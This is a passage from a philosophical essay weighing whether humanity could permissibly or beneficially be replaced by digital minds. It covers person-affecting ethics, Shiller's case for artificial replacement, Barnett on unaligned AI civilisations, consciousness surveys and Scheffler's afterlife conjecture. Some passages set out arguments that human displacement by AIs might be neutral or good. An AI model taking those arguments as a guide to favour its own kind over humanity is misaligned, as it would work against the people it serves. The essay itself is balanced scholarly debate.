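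In an extreme example from St. Jules, 8 billion humans could live at a welfare level of 1,000 each, followed by a trillion more humans at the same level. Alternatively, artificial minds could kill the 8 billion early, leaving them with 10 each, and 11 trillion minds could live at 10,000 each. The victims lose about 8 trillion units of welfare in total, but replacing just the trillion later humans with a trillion of the minds gains 9,000 trillion. Wide views that add up gains and losses will therefore usually favour even this violent replacement, unless they give extra weight to humans or to the worse off.

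Narrow views protect the living from such trades, but they give the same priority to small gains for the living. Arrhenius imagines an energy policy that slightly benefits the present population but leads to a future population with miserable lives. Without the policy, the future population would consist of different people with very good lives. On strict comparativism the policy is better, because the only people who exist in both outcomes gain from it. By the same reasoning, if replacement made each living human 1 unit better off, it would be better than CONTINUE even if every digital mind were in agony.

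### If some of the successors are miserable

The asymmetry is meant to prevent that result. It counts bad new lives against an outcome but gives good new lives no weight in its favour. Suppose that 1% of the 10 billion successors have a welfare of −20 and the rest still have 90. The 100 million miserable minds then total −2 billion units, and the other 9.9 billion total 891 billion. On the total view, the successors' combined welfare is 889 billion, and REPLACE still beats CONTINUE by a wide margin.

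With the asymmetry, the 891 billion no longer counts. Meacham's rule shows why when the only options are REPLACE and EMPTY. A happy mind has a peak of 90 and reaches it in REPLACE, so it adds no harm. A miserable mind has a peak of zero, because it doesn't exist in EMPTY, and in REPLACE it falls 20 short. REPLACE therefore does 2 billion units of harm and EMPTY does none, so we ought to choose EMPTY.

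This arithmetic applies to our own descendants too, as it does in McMahan's distant planet case. If 1% of the later humans would also have lives at −20, CONTINUE has 2 billion units against it and nothing in its favour either. Someone who uses the asymmetry to oppose digital minds on these grounds would also have to oppose having children. The philosopher Nils Holtug argued that the asymmetry therefore implies that it would be better to let the species die out.

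Mogensen replies that this conclusion doesn't follow from the asymmetry. Applied to the standard case, his argument starts from a fourth future, in which all 10 billion successors exist at level 1. By neutrality, adding those lives does not make the world worse than EMPTY. He then compares that future with the one in which 9.9 billion of the same minds are at 90 and 100 million are at −20. The gains come to about 881 billion units and the losses to about 2 billion, so the second future is plausibly better than the first. If it is, it can't be worse than EMPTY, because the first future is no worse than EMPTY.

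Anyone who gives this reply must accept that a bad thing added to a neutral thing need not make the world worse, which is Broome's complaint when he calls neutrality "greedy". If one accepts this, a miserable minority need not make either REPLACE or CONTINUE worse than EMPTY.

Thornley's classification separates the positions one can take on the two variations:

| Kind of view | Replacement costs each living human 1 unit | 1% of successors are miserable |
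|---|---|---|
| Soft | Permissible if the successors' lives are good enough | Permissible if the other lives are good enough |
| Hard | Wrong | Permissible if the other lives are good enough |
| Very hard | Wrong | Wrong |

Only a very hard view requires us to choose EMPTY over any future that contains some misery. Any large population, human or digital, will probably include some bad lives, so a very hard view is close to a general argument against having successors.

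Actualists have tried to explain the asymmetry. In *Actualism, asymmetry and extinction* (2025), St. Jules argues that if we don't create a happy person, nobody exists who would rather have existed, whereas a miserable person we create does object. St. Jules concludes that preventing extinction matters less than it does on the total view, but not that extinction would be better. Spencer finds a flaw in standard actualism. If we refrain from creating someone miserable, her misery is never actual, so the theory implies that creating her would have been permissible. His amended version holds that an act that would be wrong if we did it is wrong even if we don't do it.

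### How the verdicts change once digital minds exist

Presentists count the well-being of digital minds once those minds exist. Suppose that replacement is half complete, with 4 billion of the original humans still alive and 5 billion digital minds already running. Some of the humans want to go back to CONTINUE, which would mean shutting the minds down and reducing their lifetime well-being from 90 to 40 each, a total loss of 250 billion units. At the start, a presentist would have given this loss no weight. Now it counts in full, so a presentist who was indifferent between the two futures has a strong reason not to go back.

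Narrow views then protect the minds as they protect anyone alive. If bringing back human births made each existing mind 1 unit worse off and benefited nobody already alive, a presentist would have to oppose it, however happy the new humans would be. Presentism favours those who already exist, whether or not they are human.

Necessitarians and narrow comparativists also count the minds at this stage, because the minds now exist in every remaining option. But they could have counted them earlier, as soon as it was settled that those particular minds would exist. Actualists count the minds from the beginning if they will ever exist. Presentists start counting them when the minds start running.

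This can lead presentists to choose plans they would later want to abandon. In another of St. Jules's futures, humans have a welfare level of 2,000 and are served by 10 trillion artificial minds, whose lives are barely worth living at 1. Presentists prefer this future because it is best for people alive today. But suppose all the servants start running at once, and a reform is then proposed that would take 100 units from each of the 8 billion original humans and give each servant 1 more. The humans would lose 800 billion units in total and the servants would gain 10 trillion. Once the servants exist, presentists would have to support the reform, although they had seen nothing wrong with the original plan the day before.

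Gustafsson shows that foreseeing such a change can leave people worse off by their own standards. In his example, Alice will have 3 if Bob never exists. If we create Bob, we can then give Alice 4 and Bob 1, or give Alice 2 and Bob 5. Before Bob exists, only Alice counts, so the best outcome is the one in which she has 4. But once Bob exists, he counts too, and we would give Alice 2 and Bob 5 because that total is larger. Knowing this, we don't create Bob, and Alice gets 3. Gustafsson aims the example at actualism, but it works against presentism in the same way.

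If Alice stands for humanity and Bob for digital minds, humans would do best by creating the minds and keeping most of the benefits, which would require ignoring the minds' claims once they existed. St. Jules thinks we should take those claims into account from the start and rule out a future that would be unfair to the minds. Someone who accepts this has given up presentism, because the claims of those who don't exist yet affect what we should choose.

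## The argument that replacement is good because the successors live better

Narrow person-affecting views at most permit humanity to make way for digital minds, but Derek Shiller (*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, 2017) argues that we should make way for them. Once we can build artificial minds whose lives are much better than ours, he argues, we should arrange our own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to them. His case is impersonal rather than person-affecting, because he holds that better lives are worth having in place of worse ones even when different individuals live them. He does not excuse the loss of later humans on the ground that they never exist.

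One of Shiller's two assumptions is that we will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, emotion, creativity and the capacity for close relationships. He argues briefly in a footnote that if neural activity controls what we do, and artificial parts can perform the functions of neurons, then we can probably build something that behaves as we do, and it would be hard to deny that it has experiences too. He admits that he can't properly defend the point in a paper on ethics.

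The other assumption is that we could leave our worst traits out of our successors. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors survive, whether or not it made them happy. As a result, we age and fall ill, want things we can't have, and treat each other cruelly. Shiller thinks we need not pass any of this on to minds we design.

### From sparing future people to benefiting them

The moral part of the argument starts from the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, which many people accept. It forbids us to improve our own well-being if doing so lowers the well-being of future generations far more, even if our choice also changes who will belong to them. Shiller's example is global warming. The people who suffer most from it may owe their existence to the policies that caused it, but that hardly excuses us for benefiting from those policies.

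The Future Beneficence Principle, the positive counterpart to Nonmaleficence, tells us to make later generations much better off whenever we would lose little by comparison, again even if this changes who they are. Replacement is an extreme application of this principle. Shiller tries to show that anyone who accepts Nonmaleficence must accept Beneficence too. Many people would like to accept only Nonmaleficence, because making lives worse seems more serious than failing to make them better.

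Among people who already exist, making someone worse off is different from failing to make her better off. Stealing £100 from a stranger makes her worse off, while keeping £100 that you might have given her does not. But a policy that changes who is born doesn't lower anyone's well-being from where it was. It brings about one group of people at one level of well-being instead of another group at another level. Shiller infers that a duty not to lower future well-being can only be a duty not to choose the lower level when a higher one is available, which amounts to a duty to choose the higher one.

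Someone might answer that history has a default course, and that we must not make it worse but need not improve it. Shiller replies that there may be no default course to compare against when the whole future depends on what we choose. This reply is less convincing for replacement than for most policies, because CONTINUE looks very much like a default. People would go on having children without anyone deciding anything about the species.

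Shiller also argues that benefits to future people must count, because almost every policy with distant effects will do some harm, and if only the harms counted, we could hardly do anything. This shows that benefits can offset harms, but not that they give us a reason to act when there is no harm to offset, which the case for replacement requires. Someone could accept that happy lives compensate for unhappy ones in the same population and still see no reason to create that population.

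On a narrow person-affecting view, both principles fail when the choice changes who exists and every life is worth living. This blocks Shiller's argument, but it also rules out the objection to global warming on behalf of people who would not otherwise have been born. Wide views can keep that objection, which is why Parfit's wide principle and Meacham's view both rank REPLACE above CONTINUE.

### Why humans would have to make way

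So far the argument supports creating happy digital minds, and we might do that while also having children. With 10 billion later humans at 80 and 10 billion digital minds at 90, total well-being would be 2,340 billion, higher than in any future of the standard case. Shiller argues for extinction because land, energy, raw materials and effort are finite, and he expects that whatever sustains a human could do more good by sustaining artificial minds.

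If a digital mind needs a tenth of the resources a human needs, the resources for 10 billion later humans could support 100 billion digital minds. With welfare at 90 for each digital mind and 80 for each human, the total would be 9,000 billion units instead of 800 billion. Shiller notes that most of the argument for replacement could rest on Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, according to which parents should select the child with the best prospects. But he thinks the reason for replacement is stronger than that principle suggests, because the gain would recur in every later generation.

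Shiller does not want anyone to force replacement on people who oppose it, or to commit suicide for it. Instead, each generation might be much smaller than the last, or one generation might have artificial children rather than biological ones. He sees no reason why the last humans must despair, since they would have each other and their artificial children. He leaves open whether it would be wrong to carry on as we are, and says only that replacement is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". People might keep a right to have biological children, and if enough of them used it, humanity would not die out.

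Shiller considers three objections. One is that our imperfections may be good for us, because a life without obstacles would be shallow. He grants that obstacles can improve a life, but he thinks it extremely unlikely that we happen to have the right amount of misery. Parents don't teach their children to be bad with money so that solvency will mean more to them later. If some weakness does turn out to be valuable, even a gambling problem or a neurotic streak that ruins most attempts at love, we could build it into our successors.

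Another suggestion is to improve humans instead of replacing them. Shiller expects this to be harder than creating successors, because any repair has to work within a body that evolution did not make easy to fix. Even perfected humans would need food and space. The claim about repair depends on a guess about which technology will advance faster, and it is weaker if advanced AI would speed up medicine.

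The remaining objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that designed minds could differ from each other far more than humans do, and that humanity has been very bad for natural diversity. He adds that if a species has value in itself, keeping a token number of humans in small communities would be enough to preserve it. This is a large concession, because humanity would not be extinct in that future.

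Shiller accepts that some readers will treat his conclusion as a sign that one of his assumptions is false, and he suggests three ways out:

- **Doubt about artificial minds.** We may be unable to create them, or unable to know that we have. Shiller finds this very reasonable but precarious, because better science could remove the doubt and leave the sceptic with no moral objection.
- **Irreplaceable human value.** Humans may have some value that artificial minds could not have. The obvious candidate is that undirected natural forces produced us, but Shiller thinks it ad hoc to make naturalness a chief virtue.
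- **Weak duties to the future.** We may owe little to future generations. Shiller calls this an extreme view with few adherents.

Narrow person-affecting views, at least where a choice determines who exists, don't count the successors' better lives as a reason to create them. Someone who uses these views to dismiss the humans who would never exist therefore can't also use Shiller's argument that replacement is good because the successors would live better.

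### Why the total view does not protect humans

Shiller doesn't commit to a theory of what we owe the future, but the total view would support his argument. On that view, well-being matters regardless of who has it, so resources should go wherever they produce the most of it.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* distinguishes two ways digital minds could have stronger claims than we do. A "super-patient" would have a higher moral status, so its interests would count for more than equally strong human interests. A "super-beneficiary" could gain far more well-being than a human. Many people deny that anything could have a higher moral status than a human being. But under the total view, everything could still go to super-beneficiaries, even if a unit of their happiness counts the same as a unit of human happiness.

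Critics of utilitarianism have long used a similar case, the "utility monster", as a reason to reject the theory. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) applies it to AI companies, where many employees lean towards utilitarianism. The essay also describes a compromise from Shulman and Bostrom's paper, in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% of resources and humans receive 0.01%. On the total view, even that share is a very small waste, so it needs another justification, such as doubt about whether the total view is true.

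Shiller's rule against force also needs a justification from outside this argument. *How do most utilitarians feel about replacement thought*, a forum post, describes Simon Knutsson's case "Suboptimal Earth", in which someone can kill everyone on Earth and replace them with new beings, such as sentient machines. Traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing is right if the future sum of well-being would be even slightly greater.

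### Replacement and the turnover of generations

Matthew Barnett, in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), applies this impartiality to AI systems that do not share human preferences. Utilitarians who care about the far future usually want above all to prevent human extinction. Barnett points out that their argument fits an asteroid much better than it fits AI. An asteroid could leave the universe empty, whereas AIs that displaced us would probably build a civilisation of their own. He compares three moral perspectives:

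| Perspective | What matters most | Making AIs share human preferences | Delaying advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism, including the far future | Many happy beings, of whatever kind | Unclear, perhaps neutral | Unclear, perhaps neutral |
| Species preservationism | The survival of the human species | Clearly valuable | Clearly valuable if AI threatens the species |
| Near-termism | People alive now or soon | Clearly valuable | Probably bad if the risk of extinction is below one in three |

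The figure of one in three draws on work by the economist Chad Jones. In his models, large gains in wealth or lifespan can justify large risks to the people who would enjoy them. Barnett finds the total and near-termist perspectives the most compelling. He rejects species preservationism as speciesist, because it rules out in principle that an AI civilisation could be as valuable as a human one. That view would also permit delaying a cure for ageing by a century, with billions of deaths as a result, to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

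To support the charge, Barnett compares replacement with the ordinary turnover of generations. Everyone now alive will eventually die, and people who don't yet exist will run the world. No individual survives either process, so he suspects that people who object only to replacement care about the species as an abstract category. Barnett thinks extinction caused by AI would be terrible, mainly because of the deaths. But peaceful replacement adds no deaths to those that ageing would have caused anyway, so his reasoning gives little ground for objecting to it.

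Barnett later returned to the comparison with a choice between two futures. In one, everyone alive gets another 100 years in utopia, then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens inherit the world. In the other, everyone alive gets two hellish years and a painful death, and a new set of humans takes over. He suspects that most people would choose the utopia, and that they therefore care much less about the species than about actual people. He is probably right about the choice, but the two futures also differ enormously in how well the people now alive fare. In the standard case they fare equally well either way, so someone who chose the utopia could still prefer CONTINUE to REPLACE.

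One commenter objected that Barnett had asserted the value of an AI civilisation without evidence and then used the word "speciesism" to shift the burden of proof. Barnett answered that the uncertainty is symmetrical, since an AI civilisation could turn out far better or far worse than ours. But we know that humans are conscious and don't know whether AIs would be, and that difference counts only in favour of humans.

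Others replied that generational turnover preserves a continuity of values that replacement would end. Children share our biology and grow up in our culture, so they tend to value much of what we value. A commenter on the 2024 post illustrated this with a toy model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, and humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. An AI that copies the human mix gives your values a weight of one in a thousand, while an AI whose values are drawn at random from the whole million gives them an expected weight of one in a million.

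Barnett doubted that AI values would be close to random, because AIs learn from human data. He also noted that human values change a lot even without AI, and that utilitarianism hardly existed as a cultural force 500 years ago. Both points make replacement by AIs look more like generational turnover, but they don't show that AIs would resemble us as closely as our grandchildren will.

This exchange also limits the charge of speciesism. A person can want certain values or ways of life to continue without caring which species carries them on. The charge applies only to someone who would still object if digital minds carried on everything they wanted to preserve. Barnett suspects that even the appeal to "human values" is parochial, and suggests substituting "North American values" to see how it sounds. The charge alone doesn't settle whether we may be partial to our own kind.

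Another commenter disputed Barnett's verdict on utilitarian grounds, arguing that most of the future's value will come from people who deliberately try to create good lives, and that thoughtful humans are more likely to succeed at this than AIs with odd goals left over from training. The commenter added that even two civilisations that wanted to create good experiences could easily differ a hundredfold in how much they achieved with the same computing power.

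### Whether the successors would be conscious and live well

In the standard case the successors do only slightly better than later humans, so doubt about their consciousness can easily cancel the advantage. Suppose they have a probability *p* of being conscious, and would have no well-being otherwise. Their expected total well-being is then 900*p* billion units, compared with 800 billion for the later humans. The total view favours REPLACE only if *p* is above 8/9, or about 89%. With 100 billion successors, however, a chance of 9% would be enough, so the total view can favour replacing humanity with machines that probably feel nothing if there are enough of them.

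For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in early 2025, most of them digital-minds researchers, AI specialists, philosophers and other academics, or forecasters. The median estimate was 90% that computers with subjective experience are possible in principle, and 73% that someone will ever create one. The median probability of creation was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. Even if we accept the 90%, it is barely above the threshold for the standard case. It is also only the chance that some computer could be conscious, and the chance that our particular successors would be conscious can't be higher than that.

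The survey gives weaker support to the claim that successors would live well. Assuming that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, participants rated the net welfare of all digital minds ten years after its creation on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). The median of the 52 answers was 5, and 20% of participants expected welfare to be negative overall. Optimists thought that developers might design digital minds to be happy, or that the minds could modify themselves. Pessimists worried about painful training, monotonous work and owners who treat digital minds as tools. A median of 5 suggests that these lives would be somewhat good on balance, but Shiller's argument requires them to be much better than ours.

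Shiller also assumes that we will design our successors with their well-being in mind. But when Caviola and Saad asked participants what share of digital minds humans would create intentionally, the median answer was 37%, with wide disagreement. If most digital minds arise as by-products of useful software, nobody will have chosen their traits to benefit them.

Shiller has since worked on the question his 2017 paper set aside. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) asked experts which of 206 possible indicators of consciousness various systems have, and weighed the answers under 13 perspectives on consciousness. They gave every system the same starting probability of being conscious, one in six. For the large language models of 2024, the evidence lowered the median to 8%, compared with 0.6% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.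 It raised the median to about 49% for chickens and 85% for humans. Shiller and colleagues warn against reading these figures as real probabilities, because they depend heavily on the arbitrary starting point. They are more confident in the direction of the evidence, which was against the language models but not decisively.

The result for language models ranged from 2% to 57% depending on the perspective. They scored highest on perspectives that stress intelligence or person-like behaviour, and among the lowest on those that stress biology. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) shows the same dependence on theory. It starts from an optimistic assessment of the evidence about language models, which gives a score of 0.397. With the same evidence, the score rises to 0.793 if we put most weight on broad features such as behaviour and computation, and falls to 0.099 if we put most weight on fine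 physical and biological detail. More capable AI will not settle this disagreement by itself, because it will mostly add evidence that only one side finds relevant.

According to *The state of AI consciousness research*, a 2026 survey, Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found a set of internal representations in Claude models that seems to work like a global workspace, a kind of shared mental stage that one leading theory identifies with consciousness. When they disabled these representations while the model was writing vivid first-person descriptions of experience, the text became flat and mechanical. But the same thing happened when the model described another character's experience, so the workspace may have more to do with describing experience than with having it. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model feels anything.

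*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), a commentary on the Anthropic team's work, lists what global workspace theory requires. One requirement is that a system can report its states to itself internally, whether or not this leads to any behaviour. The team had looked for representations of what the model was poised to say, which is not obviously the same thing.

*The state of AI consciousness research* also describes forthcoming work by Cameron Berg and Patrick Butlin, who had AI models score unidentified systems against six theories of consciousness. An AI coding agent scored slightly below fish and bees. Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues have concluded that no current AI is a strong candidate for consciousness, but that current techniques could probably produce a system with many of the relevant features.

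Digital minds that are plausible successors to humanity could become common long before anyone knows whether they have lives that can go well. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) expects that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. He counts systems by visible traits such as stable goals, personality and intelligence, and leaves open whether they are conscious. In the median case, most would be virtual friends, personal secretaries and video-game characters.

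If the successors feel nothing, Shiller's case for replacement fails, although the argument that nobody is wronged would be unaffected. Barnett notes that consciousness might not matter to utilitarians who care about satisfied preferences rather than experiences. However, most participants in Caviola and Saad's survey doubted that a computer could have any welfare without experience.

The successors might also be conscious and have good lives that are a little worse than ours. If each had a welfare of 70, 10 billion of them would total 700 billion, and CONTINUE would be better on the total view. But 12 billion would total 840 billion, and REPLACE would be better again. Shiller's principles would not support replacement in that case, because he recommends it only when the successors' lives would be significantly better. On a narrow person-affecting view, neither option would be better in any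 of these cases.

Both arguments for replacement would fail if the successors were miserable. If all 10 billion successors lived at −20, the total for REPLACE would fall to 440 billion, below even the total for EMPTY, and the successors would have a complaint against whoever created them. Opponents who rely on doubts about the successors' consciousness or welfare would need another objection if good evidence showed that the successors were conscious and flourishing.

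## The objection that living and past people are harmed after all

One objection to replacement would apply even if the successors were conscious and very happy, because it concerns the humans they replace. The standard case assumes that the living lose nothing by being the last generation. Critics can accept person-affecting ethics and still deny this assumption. On a narrow view, even a small loss to the living makes replacement worse than CONTINUE, so critics don't have to show that the last humans would be miserable.

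### What the last generation would lose

The people who most obviously lose out are those who want children and go without. Finneron-Burns counts this kind of trauma as a possible ground for calling extinction wrong. In a peaceful replacement nobody forces them to go without, but people can choose to give up something they badly want. Others lose out because of someone else's choice. A woman of 60 who has always looked forward to grandchildren will be disappointed if her son freely decides to raise a digital child, or none at all.

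A mother who is disappointed that her son has no children is worse off, but he probably doesn't wrong her, since few people think parents are owed grandchildren. The no-harm argument doesn't depend on the premise that making someone worse off always wrongs them. So critics can more easily show that replacement would be worse for people like her than that anyone would wrong them.

Old age is another worry. Sixty-five years after the last birth, nobody on Earth would be under 65. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) considers how this prospect might affect people long before then. The youngest would know that there would be nobody younger to grow their food or nurse them. They might therefore become less willing to support their elders, who might in turn do less for theirs, until every living generation was harmed. This is a serious problem for EMPTY, but in REPLACE digital minds could run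 the farms and hospitals, perhaps better than we do. Scheffler himself imagined robots looking after the last humans, and later came across reports that Toyota was planning robotic nurses.

The last generation might feel a dread that good nursing could not relieve. Torres's "no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis" is that human extinction may cause suffering that other disasters don't. For example, people in trouble often tell each other that it's not the end of the world, but the last generation could not truthfully say this. Torres mainly had violent disasters in mind, but people who were safe and well fed might also find it hard to bear that no human would come after them.

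### Why it matters which generation is last

Some generation of humans has to be the last because, as Handfield points out in *A good exit*, the stars will eventually burn out and leave too little energy for life. If some generation must bear these losses, it isn't obvious what we gain by making it a later one.

In *On becoming extinct*, James Lenman (2002) argued that it doesn't matter from an impersonal standpoint when humanity disappears, but that we have personal reasons to be dismayed at the prospect. Following Lenman, Handfield compares this dismay to the feelings of people who have planned on having children and then learn that they can't. Much of what we work for needs later people to carry it on, so a generation that learns it is the last will achieve less than it had hoped.

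On a person-affecting view, though, these personal reasons are the ones that count, and Handfield shows that they give every generation a reason to put off extinction and no reason to bring it forward. Suppose that being in the last generation lowers the value of a life from 80 units to 70. If we are the last, we each have 70. If we have children and they are the last, we keep our 80 and they have 70. That is better for us, and it isn't worse for them, because otherwise they would never have existed. When they grow up, they will face the same choice and have the same reason to pass the loss on.

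This answers Lenman's question, but a little uncomfortably, because we would avoid being last by letting our children be last instead. Someone who accepts the asymmetry would at least have to stop passing on the loss of being last if it made the last lives not worth living.

The size of the last generation matters impersonally, even if the date doesn't. If each person in it loses 10 units, the total loss is 80 billion units for a generation of 8 billion people, but only 10 million for a generation of a million. David Benatar, who thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, has suggested for a similar reason that creating some new people might be justified so that humanity could die out in phases. Shiller's version of replacement, in which each generation might be much smaller than the one before, would have the same advantage, as long as the people in the shrinking generations didn't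 mind much either.

### Scheffler's infertile world

If Scheffler is right, the last generation would lose much more than children and grandchildren. In his lectures, published in 2013, he uses "the afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own death. He borrows a scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. Everyone alive can still live a normal lifespan, and the only people missing are strangers who would have been born later.

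Scheffler predicts apathy and despair. In the novel, people lose interest even in sex, and the government opens pornography shops to revive it. Scheffler doesn't insist on such details. His afterlife conjecture is that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them, and care less about them.

The conjecture is most convincing for work that takes generations to pay off. Cancer researchers willingly work toward a cure that may come long after their deaths, but they might not if there would soon be no patients. A novelist would lose her future readers, and someone who keeps up an old craft would know that the craft was about to end. Scheffler is less sure about the pleasures of food, music and nature. He suspects that even these depend partly on our seeing a human life as part of a chain of generations. But he thinks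 that relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and that friendship would probably still matter a great deal.

These are predictions about people's attitudes, and the attitudes might be mistaken. But Scheffler suggests that we tacitly assume the value of our activities depends on people actually living after us. A drug that made the last generation falsely believe others would outlive them would restore their enthusiasm, but few of them would think it as good as actual births. Scheffler leaves open whether our activities really would be worth less without later people. He finds it hard to deny that cancer research would be, but he can see both sides for a historian's planned study of Bulgarian military history.

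The difference affects how bad the harm would be and whether anyone could remedy it. If the last humans only felt that their work was pointless, good company or a cheerful temperament might be enough to protect them. But if their work really had lost its point, their lives might be going worse even while they felt fine, at least if a good life involves more than feeling good.

Susan Wolf, who replied to the lectures, doubts that the despair would be justified. According to a review of the published book, *Death and the Afterlife*, she uses the example of Alvy Singer, the boy in *Annie Hall* who won't do his homework because the universe is expanding. Scheffler would think Alvy had a point if the end were only about eighty years away. Wolf thinks people would be shaken at first but could "snap out of it", since they would still have time to make beautiful things, learn and help each other.

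Wolf may well be right, but her argument is about how people ought to react. Despair is bad for a person even when they have no good reason for it, so a person-affecting view has to count it. Her argument gives some reason to think that much of the harm could be temporary.

Harry Frankfurt, another of the respondents, doubts that so much would lose its value. Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, quotes his view that painting a marvellous picture or writing a string quartet could be enormously satisfying even if nobody would be around for long to admire it. Altshuler answers that you can think something valuable for its own sake and still not be moved to produce more of it. He imagines Frankfurt on a desert island with a quill and a scroll, certain that the sea will swallow the island soon after his death, and doubts that Frankfurt would spend his days writing a reply to Scheffler.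 But Altshuler admits that Frankfurt could say the island has no readers, whereas the last generation would have each other.

Frankfurt also wonders whether our desire for humanity to continue is as altruistic as Scheffler thinks, or just something natural selection gave us. The answer matters to how selfish we are, which interests Scheffler a great deal, but it has little bearing on harm, because people can suffer from an unfulfilled desire wherever it came from.

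Perhaps people who grew up expecting to be the last generation would mind less than people who found out in middle age. Scheffler finds this hard to believe, and thinks they would lack confidence in their activities from the start. Altshuler's criticism of Scheffler gives some reason to be more hopeful. Scheffler is struck that we take our own mortality calmly but would be horrified by an infertile world. Altshuler replies that we have always known we would die, and have chosen projects that suit mortal lives. If so, people who had always known they would be the last humans might choose projects that suited their situation. Altshuler doesn't draw this conclusion, and he accepts the afterlife conjecture. But one project he mentions, saving the African rhino from humans, would suit an infertile world because people there could complete it.

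### Whether digital successors would do instead

Scheffler's infertile world is much closer to EMPTY than to REPLACE, because in REPLACE somebody comes afterwards. A cure for cancer would be no use to digital minds, but they could read the last human novels, finish the historian's work and remember all of us by name. The harm he describes might therefore disappear if the last humans could care about digital successors the way we care about later humans.

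In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher accepts Scheffler's claim that later lives help to give ours meaning, but argues that those lives need not be human. In Scheffler's infertile world, people despair that there will be no future generations, even though those generations would be strangers with no family connection to them. Danaher infers that what matters to us is that later generations think and value roughly as we do, so that they continue our science, art and moral causes. He thinks artificial beings could do this. His model is Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who builds himself a daughter.

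Danaher also argues that artificial offspring might serve us better than children do. They could work on our projects without tiring, and they could leave the Earth more easily, since they would not need air or water and could live long enough to reach other stars. This would help with the philosopher Mark Johnston's complaint, which Danaher reports, that Scheffler turns life into a Ponzi scheme. If each generation's life has meaning only because another follows, there seems to be a need for an endless supply of generations, and there won't be one. Danaher isn't convinced by the complaint, but he thinks it sensible to hedge against it by having successors who will last as long as possible. Handfield thinks the hedge unnecessary because he assumes that our projects need to go on for a substantial time after our deaths, but not forever.

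Danaher concludes only that we have a reason to create artificial offspring, because doing so would make our own lives more meaningful, and that other considerations might outweigh this reason. He doesn't ask anyone to stop having children, and he thinks it might be best to have children and create artificial offspring too. A defender of REPLACE would have to show that artificial offspring would be enough on their own.

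Danaher comes nearest to showing this with a variation on another of Scheffler's thought experiments. In it, the next generation will consist entirely of beings like Data, and some catastrophe will destroy them all thirty days after your death. He expects that you would feel much the same despair as if they were human, and concludes that we could be just as invested in an artificial future as in a human one.

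This test is flawed because the prospect of a whole generation of sentient beings dying suddenly is horrifying in itself, whether or not they give our lives meaning. Scheffler turned from a story about an asteroid to one about infertility to remove that kind of horror. In Danaher's version, the humans have also already stopped having children, so the Data-like beings are all that is left to lose. You might be desperate to keep them and still wish there were human children as well. A better test is to ask how people in the infertile world would feel if they learned that digital minds would take over when the last human died. Many would surely be relieved, but it is much less clear that they would stop minding humanity's end.

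In a footnote, Scheffler considers almost exactly this case, in which humans are about to disappear and a new species of nonhuman persons will suddenly emerge. He thinks this might be some consolation, depending on what the new species was like and how its history was connected with ours, but he doubts that it would seem just as good to us as the survival of our own. Part of his reason is that we like to feel personally connected to the future. Someone who leaves behind friends or her community can think of the future as "a party one had to leave early" rather than a gathering of strangers. He doubts that the new species would give us that feeling.

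A defender of replacement can reply that digital minds need not be strangers. Scheffler's new species appears out of nowhere, whereas digital minds might grow up among the last humans, speak their languages and look after them when they were old. Shiller relies on something like this when he says that the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. His principle supports replacement only if it is possible "in relative comfort", so he needs this to be true. He also cites Lenman for the point that an earlier extinction isn't bad in itself, but Lenman's explanation of why people want successors counts against Shiller unless digital minds can satisfy that want.

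Company may not satisfy the desire for human children. Scheffler thinks people would see a world where no one could have children as a catastrophe, even if robots kept everyone comfortable to the end. He had simple machines in mind, and a digital daughter might be very different. Still, good company doesn't usually stop people from longing for a human child.

In *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, Metz (2016) argues that humanity's fate matters to us because we are attached to humanity, not because we contribute to it. If contributing were what mattered, we could contribute to digital minds instead, but attachments are harder to transfer. You can be glad that someone else will do your sister's job well after she has gone, but that person won't replace her as your sister.

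Danaher's argument also works only for some kinds of successor. He says it is very important that artificial offspring not be drastically different from us, and that their abilities be within the human range or slightly above it, because otherwise they might not care about our projects. That excludes the "worthy successor" Faggella hopes for, which would be far beyond us. It may also exclude many of the minds Shiller would like to design, which could differ from each other much more than humans do.

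The last humans would also find little consolation in their successors if they doubted that those successors felt anything. Danaher replies that we can only infer from behaviour that other humans are conscious, and that we should do the same for artificial offspring. But we also know that our children have brains like ours, which most machines lack. If the successors behaved exactly as if they were conscious but felt nothing, the last humans would be happy only because they were wrong about who was coming after them, rather like the people who took Scheffler's drug.

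### Whether we owe it to the dead to continue

People who have already died might also have a complaint. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020), Patrick Kaczmarek and S. J. Beard argue that ending humanity would wrong our forebears even if everyone now alive agreed to it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many people in the past made great sacrifices for the good of posterity, and some of them gave their lives.
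2. How worthwhile a sacrifice was depends partly on how much good comes of it.
3. If humanity ends, less good will come of those sacrifices.
4. We wrong people who made sacrifices for posterity if we make their sacrifices less worthwhile.
5. Therefore, ending humanity would wrong them.

The argument is ingenious because it doesn't rely on harm to people who will never exist or on the last generation being unhappy. It also appeals to a common feeling. If a woman died testing a vaccine, it seems disrespectful to let the vaccine go to waste, even if nobody living would complain.

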